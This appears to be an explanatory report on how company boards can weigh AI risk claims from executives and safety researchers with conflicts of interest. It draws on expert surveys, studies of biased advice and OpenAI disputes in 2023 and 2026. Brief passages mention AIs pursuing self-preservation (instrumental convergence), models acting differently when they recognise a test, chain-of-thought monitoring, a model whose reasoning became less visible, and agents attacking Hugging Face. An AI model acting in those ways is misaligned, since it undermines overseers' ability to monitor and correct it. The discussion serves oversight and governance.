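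| AI Impacts 2023, from Grace and colleagues | Probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 1,321 (of 2,778 respondents) | 15% |
| AI Impacts 2024, from Smartmania | Probability of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 1,489 | About 10% |
| Field | Agreement, from 1 to 5, with nine statements about AI and its risks | 111 | 10% |
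| O’Donovan and colleagues | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3,718 (of 4,260 respondents) | 4.3% |

The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which includes everyone who started the survey. The rate falls to 4.3% if it includes only the people whose answers the team analysed.

With response rates this low, the results could be misleading if worried people were more willing to answer. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the survey vaguely in their invitations and offering $50 to everyone who took part. They looked for signs of large bias and found none. The UCL team did not pay its respondents and assumes they were somewhat self-selected.

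### Companies and universities

In the 2023 survey, researchers in industry and in academia gave the same median answer, a 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. Answers differed more by the region where researchers took their first degree. The median was 10% for those who studied in Asia and 5% for those who studied in Europe or North America.

Researchers also estimated how good or bad it would be for humanity, in the long run, if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Both groups gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 5%. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful, giving extremely good outcomes a median of 12.75%, compared with 10% among academics. So if working for a company changes people's views, it may raise their hopes more than it reduces their fears.

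The UCL results are mixed. Researchers at firms were more likely than university researchers to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as a financial motive would predict. But they were also more likely to name job losses (9% against 7%) or hype (7% against 4%) as their main worry, and both worries reflect badly on the companies. A company's profits depend quite directly on whether it can train its models on other people's work for free. Even so, 43% of industry researchers thought companies should need the creator's explicit permission, close to the 47% of academics. O'Donovan and colleagues do not list existential risk among the worries that differed by sector.

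In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18%, up from 5% and 16.2% the year before. So at least half of the respondents answered 10% or more, roughly as Scott Alexander claimed. These overall figures do not show whether industry and academia still agree.

Medians are also a crude way to compare groups, because people tend to answer in round numbers. In 2023, AI Impacts put three versions of the extinction question to different people. On one version, 51.4% answered 10% or more, and the median was 10%. On the other two, slightly less than half did, and the median was 5%. A small difference in opinion can therefore double the median. Two groups can also have the same median even if their opinions differ a lot. For example, if 30% of industry researchers and 49% of academics had answered 10% or more, both medians could still have been 5%.

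### Safety researchers

Profession makes a much clearer difference. Field asked people to rate their agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and reported these averages.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
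| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Judging from the averages, the groups included only about 7 safety researchers, 14 industry professionals and 55 academics. With groups this small, a gap as large as the one between academics and industry professionals on the first statement would arise by chance about 40% of the time. A gap as large as the one between academics and safety researchers would very rarely arise by chance.

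Industry professionals disagreed most with the claim that safety work wastes time, even though people with products to launch have the most reason to resent that work. The result comes from 14 people, so it may well be due to chance.

The safety researchers' answers could reflect knowledge, career incentives or selection. Selection is especially likely in this sample because most of the researchers came from a single Cambridge fellowship programme, where Field worked.

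### Knowledge or selection

Grace and colleagues also asked people how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median estimate of extinction risk was 9% among those who had thought about them "a lot" or "a great deal", and 5% among those who had done so little or very little.

One explanation is that people become more worried as they learn more. If knowledge explained the whole gap, its effect would match that of evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, which is enough to raise a probability from 5% to 9%. Field's results offer some support for this explanation. Many experts barely knew the basic ideas of AI safety. 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The least worried people were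 also the least familiar with such ideas.

But people can be familiar with an idea without knowing whether it is true. People who can define transubstantiation are more likely than others to be Catholic, but that isn't evidence for or against the doctrine. The most worried people in Field's survey also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, which a sceptic could use to argue that ignorance causes fear.

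The other explanation, which Grace and colleagues acknowledge, is that worried people choose to spend more time on the subject. This alone could create a large gap. Suppose 500 researchers think the risk is 2%, another 500 think it is 15%, and reading about AI risk changes nobody's estimate. If 30% of the optimists and 60% of the pessimists read a lot about it, the readers will have a median estimate of 15% and everyone else a median of 2%.

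An audience at Harvard shows how much selection can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event, attendees averaged 50.5% on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, compared with 16.2% for AI researchers in the original survey. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because the Harvard question was worded slightly differently, had people choose from ranges instead of giving their own number, and was asked more than two years later.

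The difference between people who had thought more and those who had thought less is inconsistent even within the 2023 survey. On the question about good and bad outcomes, both groups gave a median of 5% for extremely bad ones. But in one of the paper's tables, 71% of those who had thought more put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, against 34% of those who had thought less. That table must contain an error, because if 71% of a group answered above 10%, its median must also be above 10%.

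### The wording of the question

O'Donovan and colleagues think the framing of the AI Impacts survey undermines its findings. In their view, it treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and asks them to put a number on a danger the survey itself suggested. They used an open question in their own research, so people could raise whatever worried them most. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, while 10.6% mentioned malicious use, 9.9% misuse and 8.8% misinformation.

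The 3.4% depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team counted worries about "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, although the AI Impacts question covers disempowerment and, in one version, loss of control. Together the three categories come to at most 8.4%, which is still a small minority. The total may be lower because a single answer could fall into more than one category.

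Both surveys could be accurate. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, because she thinks misinformation is almost certain. But someone who really believed there was a 1 in 20 chance of everyone dying might be expected to mention it. The open answers give some reason to suspect that many people answer 5% when asked for a number but seldom think about extinction otherwise.

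Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where she attributes people's low opinion of the method to misunderstandings. To show how much wording matters, the 2023 paper cites a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. In the survey itself, respondents gave a median of 10% to extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI, but only 5% to the same outcome caused by AI advances in general. The general case includes the specific one, so it cannot be less likely.

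The two teams also have stakes in the dispute. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, paid for the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and Jack Stilgoe, on the UCL team, criticises rules built around imagined future dangers. Each team chose a question likely to produce the answer it expected, perhaps without meaning to, much as experts in other fields tend to favour the side they are attached to. A director should therefore check what each team asked before relying on its percentage.

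Newer polls need the same care. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Only 9.7% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be extremely negative, but 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a study in which more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm in the next five years without more safeguards. That study's definition of catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion, so the 10% figure covers outcomes much less severe than extinction.

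### Why the surveys do not settle a boardroom dispute

The industry respondents to the 2023 survey were published researchers at all kinds of companies, and most have little in common with the executives who reassure a board. A respondent who works on recommendation software at a retailer, for example, may lose nothing if a frontier company delays a model. Academics are not a neutral comparison group either, since many hope for grants or jobs from the same companies.

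Public statements by employees of frontier companies don't show how many of their colleagues agree. In July 2026, 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, so some senior people want at least the option of slowing down. But only people who agree with a petition sign it, and Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees.

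The nonprofit Palisade Research has published interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. According to Smartmania, Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety team members are overrepresented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

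Like Jacob Coxon's warning, these forecasts concern AI in general and are little help in judging a particular model. The 2023 respondents, taken together, gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, so probably much of the danger they had in mind would come from systems that did not yet exist. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction this century at 20% may think next month's model is harmless, while another who puts it at 0.1% may refuse to release the same model because it helps criminals steal money.

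Two groups can also have similar medians when money has biased them in opposite directions. In the UCL survey, 5% of researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, against 1% of those who did not think so. Suppose companies attract people who expect AI to become very powerful, and owning shares lowers their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. Suppose universities attract people who doubt that AI will become so powerful, and the prospect of grants for studying the danger raises their estimate from 3% to 5%. A survey would then find the same estimate in both groups.

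### Surveying the same people twice

It would be better to survey the same researchers before and after some of them join AI companies. Suppose that while they are all still at university, those who later join estimate the risk at 12% on average, and the others estimate it at 16%. The 4-point gap is a selection effect, because it existed before any company paid them. If the joiners average 9% two years later while the others still average 16%, something about joining has probably lowered their estimates by 3 points.

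Employees might lower their estimates of AI risk because of money or because of what they learn about the company's safeguards. The researchers could separate these explanations by comparing people who received shares with people who did similar jobs for cash alone. If estimates fell equally in both groups, the shares would be an unlikely cause. The first survey should come before anyone applies for a job, since people may start to change their minds once they want to be hired. The researchers should also keep surveying people who leave, or the results will increasingly reflect those who were comfortable enough to stay.

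*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, provides a precedent for contacting the same people again. It reports a 2019 survey of people who had answered an earlier AI Impacts survey. The group's date for an even chance of human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076, but too few people took part twice for the change to be statistically significant.

A study of job changes would need many more participants because estimates of extinction risk vary so widely, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points in the 2023 survey. If each person's two answers had a correlation of 0.7, the study would need about 200 people who joined companies and 200 who did not to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the two groups' average changes. If 1 in 20 researchers joined a company each year, finding 200 within a year would require starting with about 4,000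 people, more than answered the 2023 survey. AI Impacts could start by asking respondents to its next survey for permission to contact them again when they change jobs.

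## Can directors discount by the right amount?

Even if researchers measured how much a job at an AI company changes people's views, directors would still have to apply the right correction to each person they hear from. Ordinary people did this well in Young and de‐Wit's study, but the researchers had told them which side each source always took. Doctors, investors and students who had to judge for themselves how far an interest had distorted advice did worse.

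### Doctors and drug company trials

Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, tested whether doctors adjust their suspicion to the quality of the evidence. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), 269 internists read summaries of trials of three made-up drugs. The researchers randomly varied each trial's rigor, for instance its blinding, sample size and length of follow-up. They also varied what the summary disclosed about funding.

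The doctors were more willing to prescribe a drug after a stronger trial. But their confidence also depended on who paid for the trial. It was highest for trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency, and lower for those funded by a drug company, as NEJM Clinician reports. They discounted industry trials by a similar amount whether the methods were good or bad, according to Medical Xpress (2012).

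Nobody can say whether that discount was too large on average, because the drugs did not exist. Some suspicion of well-run industry trials is reasonable, since the Cochrane reviewers found that the usual quality checks did not explain why sponsored studies had more favorable results. But a doctor who distrusts industry trials because she expects sloppy methods should distrust a trial less when she sees that its methods are sound.

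A flat discount misleads a board most when the evidence is strong. One way to halve a report's weight is to take the square root of its likelihood ratio, so that two independent half-weight reports count as much as one full report. If directors did this to everything the safety staff told them, a hunch with a ratio of 1.5 would raise the chance of danger from 10% to 12% instead of 14%, which hardly matters. A failed test confirmed by an outside laboratory, with a ratio of 8, would raise it from 10% to 24% instead of 47%.

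Other doctors discounted little or not at all. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a three-arm trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that these disclosures greatly affected their confidence in a study's conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists rated a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic drug about the same whether or not they learned that industry had funded it, which was strikingly at odds with the attitudes they expressed toward drug companies. A director may likewise sincerely say that she discounts what people tell her according to their interests, and then not do it.

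### Investors and "buy" recommendations

Stock analysts tend to rate shares too favourably, particularly when they work for a bank that helped the company sell them. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, used trading records from the New York Stock Exchange to see which investors allowed for this bias when real money was at stake.

An earlier version of the study, Malmendier and Shanthikumar's *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, found that large traders, mostly institutions, showed no unusual reaction to a "buy" recommendation and sold after a "hold". Small traders bought after a "buy" and did nothing after a "hold". Large traders were also more sceptical of praise from analysts with a conflict of interest. Small traders did not distinguish between analysts, and their trades earned abnormally low returns. The published version reports that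 large traders still bought after a "strong buy", so they did not ignore analysts altogether.

It made sense for investors to sell when stock analysts said "hold", because analysts rarely said anything worse. By the end of the 1990s, they issued about 50 "buy" recommendations for every "sell", according to figures that Daylian Cain, who studies conflicts of interest, cites in his dissertation. Directors can interpret an executive's statements the same way. If she has called every previous model "ready" and calls this one "ready, with close monitoring", that may be the closest she comes to a warning.

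Directors, however sophisticated they are about business, have had little chance to learn how much to discount a claim for the speaker's motives. They hear a few safety reports a year and may never find out which were right, whereas large investors see thousands of investment recommendations and soon learn what happened to the price.

### Too much suspicion and too little

People also overestimate how selfish others are. *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) cites studies showing that people readily attribute others' judgements to bias, and even exaggerate its role. One of these, by Miller and Ratner (1998), looked at the bias of letting self-interest sway decisions about the greater good.

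*The norm of self-interest* (Miller, 2001) proposes that Western culture treats self-interest as both normal and proper, so people speak and act as though they care more about material gain than they do. An executive who delays a model because it frightens him might tell colleagues that he is protecting the brand, since that sounds more businesslike. Directors who believe him will conclude that he responds only to money and will discount his next reassurance too heavily.

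Suppose an executive's shares lead her to tell the board that 45% of dangerous systems are safe, but the directors think she does this for 70% of them. She also calls 95% of safe systems safe. Her reassurance should lower the directors' estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to 5%, but they will lower it only to 7.6%. If they release a system only when that estimate is below 6%, they will hold back one that they should have released.

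Familiarity can lead directors to discount too little. Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes research in which many people accepted that conflicts of interest might affect doctors in general, but few could imagine that their own doctor would be affected. Directors may similarly trust a chief executive they chose and meet every month, but suspect a safety researcher they know only as a member of a movement.

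Listeners also discount too little when someone gives them a number and they have little other information. Cain and Don Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people lived in the United States, and offered prizes for accuracy. Each question came with a suggested answer 50% above or below the correct one. Some students read a warning that the suggestion came from a person who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others read that it was random, or that its source might have wanted to influence them. The students' answers shifted strongly towards the suggestions, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

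A director who hears an executive put the risk at 1% may end up thinking in terms of 2% or 3%, even after deciding to ignore him. She can guard against this by writing down her own estimate before she hears his.

### How advisers respond to being discounted

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it, so that listeners can decide how much to discount the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can leave listeners worse off, partly because advisers change their advice when they disclose.

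Their experiment, which Cain's dissertation of the same name describes in detail, used 147 students and six jars of coins holding $18.16 on average. Advisers examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. Listeners saw the suggestion, then saw the jar for ten seconds from about three feet away. They earned more for an accurate guess. Some advisers also earned more when the listener was accurate. Others earned more when the listener guessed too high, and only some of their listeners knew this.

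| Average across the jars | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers with a conflict exaggerated more than twice as much when the listener knew about it. Listeners who read the disclosure discounted the advice by about $4 more than listeners whose advisers had no conflict, but the advice they received was almost $8 higher. Their average guess was very close to the true average only because their high and low guesses cancelled out, and they made the largest errors on individual jars. They also earned less than listeners whose advisers hid the conflict, and their advisers earned more,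 though both differences narrowly missed statistical significance.

One flaw in the jar experiment was that people generally underestimated the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. A follow-up with 261 people avoided this by using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each listener kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers had to copy out the disclosure by hand. The houses sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict of interest about $236,000, and those who disclosed it about $255,000. This time listeners discounted the advice significantly, which tended to improve their guesses, but Cain reports that disclosure affected people's earnings much as it had in the jar experiment.

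Cain gives two explanations for the exaggeration, which Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined in later experiments (*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, 2011). Advisers may exaggerate because they expect their advice to be discounted, or because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. In the second case, an executive who declares his shares at the start of a meeting could then feel free to argue as hard as he likes. Cain adds that a listener who knows what the adviser stands to gain may feel pressure to go along. For example, it is harder for a director to vote for a delay when the chief executive has just said what it will cost him.

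If a board halves every probability that safety staff give it, a researcher who believes the risk is 10% can convey her true view by saying 20%. A colleague who also believes it is 10%, and says so, will leave the board thinking 5%, which gives the colleague a reason to exaggerate next time.

Laboratory experiments may make disclosure look better or worse than it is. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. A board cannot switch chief executives every time it doubts a report, but it can consider a reputation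 for exaggeration when deciding promotions and pay.

### Why interested speakers become vague

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a speaker with a stake in the listener's decision can credibly tell a listener who cannot check the claims. In their model, the speaker reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and these ranges widen as the two sides' interests diverge.

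Suppose a model's danger lies between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely. An executive knows the level. The board wants its precautions to match it, but the executive wants them 10 points lower. If the directors believed exact figures, he would report 50 when the truth was 60. Once they learned to add 10, he would report 40, so no exact figure is believable.

An executive who wants precautions set 10 points below the true level of danger, on a 100-point scale, can be believable if he gives a rough level instead of an exact number. Suppose he says only "low", which the board takes to mean below 70, or "high", meaning above it. The board sets its precautions at the middle of the range, which is 35 or 85. If the true level is 80, he wants 70, so he says "high" because 35 would be far too lax even for him. If the true level is 65, he wants 55, so he says "low" because 35 is closer to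 that than 85 is. He has no reason to lie in either case.

If the gap between what he and the board want were 5 points, he could credibly distinguish three ranges, divided at about 53 and 87. If it were 25 points or more, he would always say "low", and the board would learn nothing.

The ranges are also uneven. "Low" covers 70 points of the scale and "high" only 30, so the board learns more from the executive's warning than from his reassurance. A safety researcher who wanted precautions 10 points too high would give a precise reassurance and a vague warning.

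Directors who press a speaker with a stake in the decision for a precise number may therefore get one that means no more than "low". But the model assumes that nobody can check the claim or punish a false one later. A board that scores its advisers' predictions, or sends their test results to an outside laboratory, can expect more detail.

### When it helps to hear both sides

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model Of Expertise*, added a second expert, who speaks after the first. Consulting the second expert always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction.

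The reason is easier to see in a simpler arrangement, where neither expert hears the other. Suppose the executive wants precautions 10 points too low, the researcher wants them 10 points too high, and both know the true level of danger. The executive can now credibly say "high" only when the danger is above 80, and the researcher can credibly say "low" only when it is below 20. If they disagree, the danger is between 20 and 80, and the board sets its precautions at 50. Across all cases, the board's precautions miss the true level by an average of 11 points, compared with 14.5 when it hears only the executive and 25 when it hears neither expert.

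A board should expect executives and safety researchers to disagree most of the time, and here their disagreement points to a moderate danger. Agreement is more informative because it means one side has spoken against its own interest.

Hearing both sides stops helping if they are too partisan. An earlier version of the paper, Krishna and Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (1999), says that "a cabinet of extremists is of no value". In the example, if each wanted the precautions to be wrong by 25 points or more, the executive would always say "low" and the researcher "high", so the board would hear the same argument about every model.

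The two sides' interests may also be less opposed than they look. A researcher and an executive who disagree about next month's release may both own shares, and both would lose if the company stopped training large models altogether. On whether to stop, hearing from the second might therefore add little to hearing from the first. The board would need someone who could accept a halt without losing money or a job.

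Directors can also learn more by letting the experts answer each other. Krishna and Morgan show that when each expert speaks once, the decision maker never learns everything the experts know, but an extended debate with a chance of rebuttal can reveal all of it. This gives a board reason to let the safety staff reply after the executives respond to their warning, and to let the executives answer that reply.

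These results assume that both experts know the truth and that the listener knows how each is biased. Both assumptions may fail at an AI company. If nobody has tested whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, directors can learn from a debate only that the answer is unknown. And if directors wrongly think a neutral researcher wants extra precautions, they will discount an honest report.

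### Equal discounts favour the default

Directors who can't tell which side is more biased may discount both equally. This pushes them back towards whatever they would have done without hearing either side, so it is less neutral than it sounds.

In the original invented example, the warning and the reassurance together raise the board's estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to 19.7%. If the board holds back any system with a chance above 15%, it holds this one back. If it ignores both sides, its estimate returns to 10% and it releases the system, as the executives wanted, even though it gave their reassurance no weight.

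Under a stricter rule, ignoring both sides can favor the safety staff instead. Suppose the board releases a system only if the chance of danger is below 5%, and the executives are the more discerning side, so that the same two reports lower that chance to 4.8%. A board that listened to both sides would release the system. A board that ignored them would return to its estimate of 10% and block the release, as the safety staff wanted.

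Even if the board only halves the weight it gives both reports, that is enough to change either decision.

| Example and rule | Full weight to both | Half weight to both | No weight to either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff more discerning; release unless danger exceeds 15% | 19.7%, hold back | 14.2%, release | 10%, release |
| Executives more discerning; release only if danger is below 5% | 4.8%, release | 7.0%, hold back | 10%, hold back |

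When directors distrust both sides, the side favoured by the default gains. If a release will go ahead unless the board objects, the executive behind it does not need to persuade the directors that the system is safe. He can admit that he has an interest, add that the safety team has one too, and leave the directors to conclude that they can trust nobody. A safety researcher could use the same tactic under a stricter rule that blocked release unless the board approved it.

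At OpenAI, a release that leadership has approved goes ahead unless the board reverses it, so a committee that believed no one's claims would probably let approved releases proceed. The company later proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a frontier training run continues, which would shift the default toward stopping, at least for training.

The starting estimate matters as much as the rule. If directors started at 20% and ignored everyone, they would block a release even under the 15% limit. Whoever supplied that figure, perhaps in a briefing months earlier, would then have more influence than anyone at the meeting. Before discounting both sides, directors should ask where their own estimate came from and whether to discount its source too.

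### The directors' own reasons for distrust

A director's own interests can distort her judgement of whom to distrust. In the first example, the board assumed a 0.2 probability that the safety staff were biased towards warning. A director who raises this to 0.5 lowers the combined estimate from 19.7% to 12%, and can vote for release. In the second example, the board assumed that executives would reassure it in 30% of cases where a system was dangerous. A director who thinks 35% is more realistic raises the estimate from 4.8% to 5.5%, and can vote against release. Nobody could prove either adjustment wrong, so a director who owns shares or has friends in AI safety can easily reach the answer she would like.

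A director probably won't notice if her own bias distorts how much she discounts. Pronin, Lin and Ross had 91 Stanford students compare themselves with their peers on traits such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. The students then read that most people do this. Only 24% of the 79 accepted that they had overrated themselves, while 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest.

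In another of their experiments, pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence. One student in each pair, chosen at random, received a high score and the other a low one. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid than their partner did. Students in those pairs rated how much the scores had influenced their own and their partner's opinions of the test, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave their partner an average of 4.30 and themselves 3.57.

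These groups were small, but Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated two of the original studies with a total of 969 people and again found that people thought they were less biased than others. They also cite research in which doctors thought that gifts from drug companies strongly influenced their colleagues but not themselves. The Dutch psychiatrists fit this pattern, since those who took money from a drug company, or received visits from its representatives, found the fictitious trial more credible.

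Disagreement makes the problem worse because, as Pronin (2007) argues, people tend to infer that anyone who disagrees with them is biased. Colleagues can help, since people spot bias in others more readily than in themselves, though they may also see it where there is none. Before anyone reports on a new model, each director could write down how often she expects executives and safety researchers to warn about dangerous systems and about safe ones. The board could then compare these estimates and discuss the largest differences. A director who wanted to change her estimates after hearing the reports would have to give a reason she would accept from a colleague who favoured the opposite decision.

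## How motives were weighed at OpenAI in 2023 and 2026

OpenAI's directors have not published how far they trust executives or safety staff, but two disputes give some clues. In November 2023 the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him within days. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote to the board's Safety and Security Committee. In both disputes, it was easier to find suspicions about motive than evidence that could confirm them.

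### The removal of Sam Altman

The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written three days later, collects the explanations that followed. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, told staff that the removal was necessary to ensure that OpenAI's technology benefited all of humanity. Some took this to mean that Altman was moving too fast. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then told staff that the decision came from a breakdown in communication, not from anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Emmett Shear, the new interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety".

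Shear's denial deserves more weight than Lightcap's because the directors had chosen Shear, and a safety emergency would have made their decision to remove Altman easier to defend. But Shear was new to the job and probably knew little beyond what the directors had told him. His wording also doesn't rule out a general loss of trust that partly concerned safety, such as the deception about safety protocols that Sutskever alleged in his memos. Neither Shear nor Lightcap described the directors having to weigh a warning about a particular model against an executive's reassurance, so the episode can't show whose judgement of danger was better.

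In 2023, OpenAI's directors acted on distrust of their chief executive. If a chief executive is not candid, his reassurances are weak evidence, because he would be almost as likely to give them if they were false. Directors who believe this can check his claims through someone else or replace him. OpenAI's board replaced him and gave the public no example of what he had concealed, so outsiders could not judge whether its distrust was reasonable.

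### Effective altruism and the share sale

Two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked in the effective altruism movement. The movement's reputation had collapsed a year earlier, when Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its best-known followers, lost his fortune. Anyone who already distrusted the movement could explain the removal as the work of people who had expected an AI disaster all along.

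That explanation covers only part of the board. It had six members, including Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who resigned in solidarity with him. Without their votes, a majority required all four other members. Two of those four were Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, a founder of the website Quora, and Platformer mentions no link to effective altruism for either. Even if the movement's ideas had decided the other two votes, the removal would have failed without Sutskever's and D'Angelo's.

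Ann Skeet (2023), who works on leadership ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, makes a more specific criticism in *OpenAI’s board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice*. She thought that Toner had violated her duty of loyalty by co-writing the paper that favoured Anthropic's approach to safety, and that Toner should have left the board first if she felt strongly about writing it. This criticism concerns Toner's conduct rather than her beliefs, and anybody can read the paper.

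Skeet was just as suspicious of the staff. By Monday afternoon, more than 95% of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman and Brockman returned. Altman had been arranging a tender offer, in which employees could sell shares for cash. Investors valued the company at up to $90 billion, and few would have paid that much if the staff had left. Skeet concluded that the employees might be more interested in profit than the board was.

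An invented example shows how much the sale could weaken the letter as evidence. Suppose the directors thought there was a 50% chance they had made a mistake, and expected such a letter 90% of the time after a mistake and 20% of the time after a sound decision. The letter should then raise their estimate to 82%. If the sale made such a letter 70% likely even after a sound decision, the letter should raise their estimate only to 56%. The large number of signatures adds little in the second case, because the same sale influenced nearly everyone.

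The threat to resign is weak evidence that OpenAI's staff were acting against their financial interest. Those who left would have missed the share sale, but they stood to lose nothing if the threat worked, and Microsoft had offered to hire them if it failed. They may also have had motives other than money. Altman was popular, the board had explained very little, and refusing to sign would have been uncomfortable when nearly all their colleagues had signed. Nobody has shown how many people signed for each reason.

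Whatever the letter was worth as evidence, it put pressure on the board, because OpenAI could do neither research nor business if its staff left. According to Skeet, the board had responded that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. By Monday, though, Sutskever had apologised for his part in the removal and wanted Altman back. His change of mind came after the revolt began, so it is weak evidence that he had come to think Altman candid. He may have decided that the company would not survive unless Altman returned.

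### Three dismissals in October 2026

The dispute of October 2026 had more to do with safety. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Korbak was also the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had allowed to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Jasmine Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

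Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, describes what led OpenAI to dismiss three safety researchers. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that a new technique had made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their Signal messages to Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

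The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published their reply a week later as *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They told the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies that they had not leaked to The Information and did not believe they had gone beyond their jobs in talking to outsiders. They wrote that company policy on the Hugging Face investigation was "being developed in real time" and that Korbak had followed it as it then stood. They asked OpenAI to bring in outside auditors as it had promised, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups. They also warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

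In a statement on 9 October, reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. It said the decision was "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also praised the researchers' work and agreed that the industry must keep its models monitorable. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also told NPR that each of the three had broken the rules more than once. The company has not said publicly what any of them disclosed.

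Korbak and OpenAI gave conflicting accounts of why he was dismissed. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). When OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct to Fortune, it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

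### What a director could infer

The two denials are very weak evidence, because each side would have said much the same thing whether or not its denial was true. Researchers who had leaked secrets would probably deny it to protect their careers and avoid a lawsuit, and a company that had punished its critics would deny that too.

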